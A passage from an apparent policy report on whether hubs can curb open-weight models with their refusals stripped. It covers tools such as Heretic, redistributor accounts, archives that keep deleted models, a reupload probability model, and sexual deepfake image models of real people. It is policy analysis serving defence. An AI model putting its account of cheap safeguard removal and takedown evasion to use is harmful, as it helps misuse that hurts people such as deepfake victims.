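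These methods also struggle with models that have several parents and models trained to imitate another model's answers. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can make it even harder to trace. Developers can put a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into the weights, but common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable.

A model's ancestry alone doesn't show whether its safeguards are intact. A model for drafting contracts and a model without refusals may both descend from the same version of Qwen. Tracing ancestry is more useful after a hub has identified one modified model by other means, because the hub can then look for renamed and compressed versions of that model.

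Hubs also rely on their users to report problems. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository on the site opens a public discussion. The uploader can respond and other people can add evidence, but anyone who wants the file can also see that it may be removed and download it first.

### What happened after earlier removals

Hubs can restrict a flagged model instead of deleting it. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes options that include making the model less visible and limiting who can download it. The company has sometimes responded slowly. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that thousands of AI models of real people were still available more than a week after 404 Media had reported them.

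Because of Civitai's ban, more than 5,000 of the banned models ended up on Hugging Face, a larger and better-known site. Users began organizing on the chat service Discord to save the models after Civitai indicated that its rules would have to change, and they stepped up the effort when it announced the ban. Civitai gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. This notice was fair to uploaders, but it also gave other users time to make copies.

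The disappearance of the Hugging Face account Triangle104 is the closest thing to an experiment in removing modified language models. The account had made 936 compressed copies of such models, about 11% of those 10a Labs counted. Its profile and models vanished some time after the count. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them or why, so the owner may have left. 10a Labs reports that copies of the models persist elsewhere, and concludes that removal at the source doesn't meaningfully reduce supply.

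That conclusion is plausible for models that other people had also repackaged. But 10a Labs didn't report how many of the 936 models had a surviving equivalent or measure whether downloads fell. Someone who wanted one of these models may have found another copy right away, chosen a different model or given up.

The figures for image models are better. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make fake sexual images of real people. They collected 80,366 posts over 41 days in early 2026 and found links to 4,216 models that were still accessible. Publishers had explicitly described 1,451 of these models as sexual.

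A single public archive, which keeps models that other sites have removed, provided access to 98.7% of the sexual models. Cui and colleagues withhold its name to avoid sending it more visitors. Of the models shared there, 99.6% first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original site had deleted 63.0% of them at least once, but people could still download the deleted models through other links.

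If that percentage applies to the sexual models, about 900 of them were still available after hubs removed them. This is good evidence that deletion often fails, but not of how often. Cui and colleagues counted only working links that forum users shared, so their sample could not include a model that had disappeared completely. If the hubs deleted 1,000 such models in all, then deletion failed about 90% of the time, but if they deleted 20,000, it failed less than 5% of the time. Similarly, deleted models will make up a large share of any archive that collects them, however often deletion works.

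Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should concentrate on preventing harmful models from being published. That is sensible advice, though their data can't show that screening would work better than removal. The results may apply less well to language models. At least 59.6% of the sexual models were small add-ons trained to depict one person, which are much easier to archive than a 140 GB language model.

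The study also includes an example of people restoring a filtered ability and sharing the results, which the surveys of language models didn't find. The developers of Wan, Alibaba's video generator, report that they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data. People have fine-tuned it to produce sexual content anyway, and Cui and colleagues attribute 66.5% of the board's AI-generated videos to Wan. But the missing material in this case, sexual images, is easy to find on the internet, while good data on making a pathogen more dangerous is not.

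### When a removed model comes back

A deleted model can return in two ways. Someone who has a copy can upload it again, or someone can repeat the attack. Suppose that *k* people downloaded the model before the hub deleted it. Let *r* be the chance that any one of them uploads it again within a year, and *s* the chance that somebody repeats the attack and publishes the result. If all these events are independent, the chance that the model returns within the year is

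1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

In the table, one downloader in a thousand is assumed to upload the model again. The assumed chance that somebody repeats the attack is 99% if it takes few resources and 5% if it takes many. All these figures are invented.

| Downloads before removal | Chance of return after a cheap attack | Chance of return after a costly attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 5% |
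| 100 | 99% | 14% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 65% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If an attack is easy to repeat, how quickly the hub removes the modified model makes almost no difference. Nearly all the modified language models now on hubs were made with such attacks. Anyone with Heretic can remove the refusals from a small model in a few minutes to a couple of hours, so a deleted model may be back the same day under another name.

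After a costly attack, how quickly a hub removes the modified model matters a great deal. Perplexity's altered version of DeepSeek-R1, an expensive modification of a very large model, was downloaded 57,030 times in one month, or about 1,900 times a day. At that rate, a hub that deleted a similar model within an hour would leave about 80 copies in circulation and a 12% chance that the model would return. If the hub waited a week, there would be more than 13,000 copies and the model would almost certainly return. A file from an unknown producer would probably spread more slowly, giving the hub more time.

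Durable safeguards and the removal of modified models strengthen each other. Without removal, even a safeguard that is hard to break stops protecting against later users once someone publishes a modified model. If safeguards are weak, producers will upload new copies faster than hubs can delete them. When safeguards are strong and removal is quick, people who want a modified model have to find one of the few existing copies or repeat the attack.

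Early removal also undoes some of the saving from sharing. In the earlier example, an attack that cost $20,000 and served 216,000 users cost about nine cents per user. If a hub stops distribution after 100 downloads, the cost is $200 per download. An attacker who only wants to cause harm may not care, but a company or sponsor that needs a large audience to justify the expense would have less reason to pay for the attack.

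The table leaves out the producer, who still has the file and is much more likely than an ordinary downloader to upload it again. When one hub rejects the model, the producer can try another. Screening at upload therefore works best if the main hubs share what they find, or if the producer is willing to accept a refusal. Among the more likely publishers of restored knowledge is a biotechnology company that restored a model's knowledge of virology for research. Such a company might well accept a refusal, while an activist who wanted the model to be public would keep trying.

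Even if the attack was cheap, removing the modified model may deter people who won't search for long. The 4chan board offers some evidence that small obstacles matter. It had links to free models and to guides that required no knowledge of machine learning, yet in 41 days people posted 16,876 requests for someone else to make the images. Cui and colleagues found matching responses to only 22.6% of them, though they think the true rate is higher. Some of the people asking probably lacked a good enough graphics card. But many others seem to have preferred asking a stranger to following instructions, and they might also give up if a model were harder to find.

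Removing modified models from a hub makes them harder to find, and how much that helps depends on the user. It could reduce impulsive misuse, such as a teenager making fake nude pictures of a classmate. It won't stop someone who has spent months planning an attack, because that person will spend another ten minutes looking for a model.

### Where to intervene

Acting against producers is slow when more than a thousand people can make the same modification and most have published only one model. It makes more sense when the attack required substantial resources, because there may then be only one producer, and the fewest copies exist when the model is first uploaded.

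10a Labs calls redistributors the narrowest point in the supply chain, because three accounts made about half of the compressed copies. Modified models make up 80% of what mradermacher, the largest of these accounts, has published, so suspending it would affect fairly few ordinary models. But suspending RichardErkhov would take down at least 24,000 ordinary models along with the modified ones.

There are few redistributors, but others could replace them. 10a Labs attributes their output to partly automated systems, public requests and teamwork, all of which somebody else could set up. If mradermacher disappeared, users might have to wait or compress the models themselves, which would be a nuisance for beginners. For a while, its absence might reduce supply more than deleting one producer's account would, but the effect is unlikely to last for years.

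Removing a model from a registry could be an easy way to change which models people build into software by default, if ease of installation drives their choices. Ollama's registry offers the Dolphin models, which are used by 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found. If Ollama dropped them, existing copies would still work and programmers could download the files elsewhere, but new projects might use whatever the registry still offered.

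A single tool, Heretic, produced more than half of the new original models in early 2026, which makes tools look like an attractive target. But a program is even easier to copy than a model, and DVD publishers learned that banning one that is already popular helps little. GitHub could still make such a tool harder to find or disrupt its updates, which matter because new models often have new designs that an old version can't handle. However, other tools exist, and a ban would also affect people who use the same code to study how refusals work.

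Datasets may deserve more attention than any of these, since a public collection of the material filtered out of models' training data would help people attack every filtered model. Hubs that screen uploads for hazardous science should therefore check datasets at least as carefully as models. Deleting the 178 known datasets for removing safeguards would be much less useful, because an attacker needs so few examples to make a model stop refusing.

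Companies that run models for customers can act where hubs can't. They have customers' account and payment records, and they can cut off a customer at any time. *Guardrails Under Test*, in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), argues that these companies should make proportionate checks on customers who make large-scale use of models without refusals. Such checks wouldn't affect an 8-billion-parameter model on somebody's laptop, but hardly anyone can run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home, so most people who wanted a modified version would depend on a hosting company. The article warns that a company could offer such a model from a country with permissive laws.

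Almost all models trained to depict a particular person target female celebrities, so deleting them mainly protects famous women. Yet 55.8% of the fake images and videos that Cui and colleagues found showed people who weren't celebrities. Newer methods need only one photograph and a general-purpose model that can produce sexual content, so to protect ordinary people, a hub has to act on those general models and the tools that run them.

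### The costs of removal

A broad ban would make modified models harder to study, because most of what people know about them comes from public copies. The two models without refusals in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, for example, came from mainstream repositories. If producers moved to private channels, nobody could count their models or notice when a new tool appeared. The British law partly addresses this problem by letting the government authorize organizations to possess the banned image generators for testing, though an independent researcher might find it hard to get permission.

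Removing modified models from a hub would also deny them to lawful users. Those without technical skills would lose the most, since an expert can remove a model's refusals again. A hub could instead require people to identify themselves before downloading certain models. That would preserve most research and leave a record for investigators, but it would also expose people with good reasons for privacy, and anyone who had downloaded a model could still pass it on anonymously. Such a requirement seems more reasonable for a few highly capable models than for thousands of small ones whose refusals anyone could remove.

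Pressure from payment companies made Civitai act quickly, but those companies act in their own commercial interests, and users have no obvious way to appeal to them. Users can more easily challenge a rule that a hub has published and applies consistently.

Removal also moves some models to less visible sites. This can still help, because those sites will have fewer casual users, but the remaining users may be more determined and the new host may refuse to cooperate with anyone. Many models won't have to move. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied were already on at least one other hub, without any general ban.

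Weidmann, the creator of Heretic, told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available in case sites such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models. His plan would probably work, because anyone with Heretic and the original weights can remake a deleted model without an archived copy. It would be much less useful to someone who wants knowledge that was filtered out of the training data, because Heretic can't restore it.
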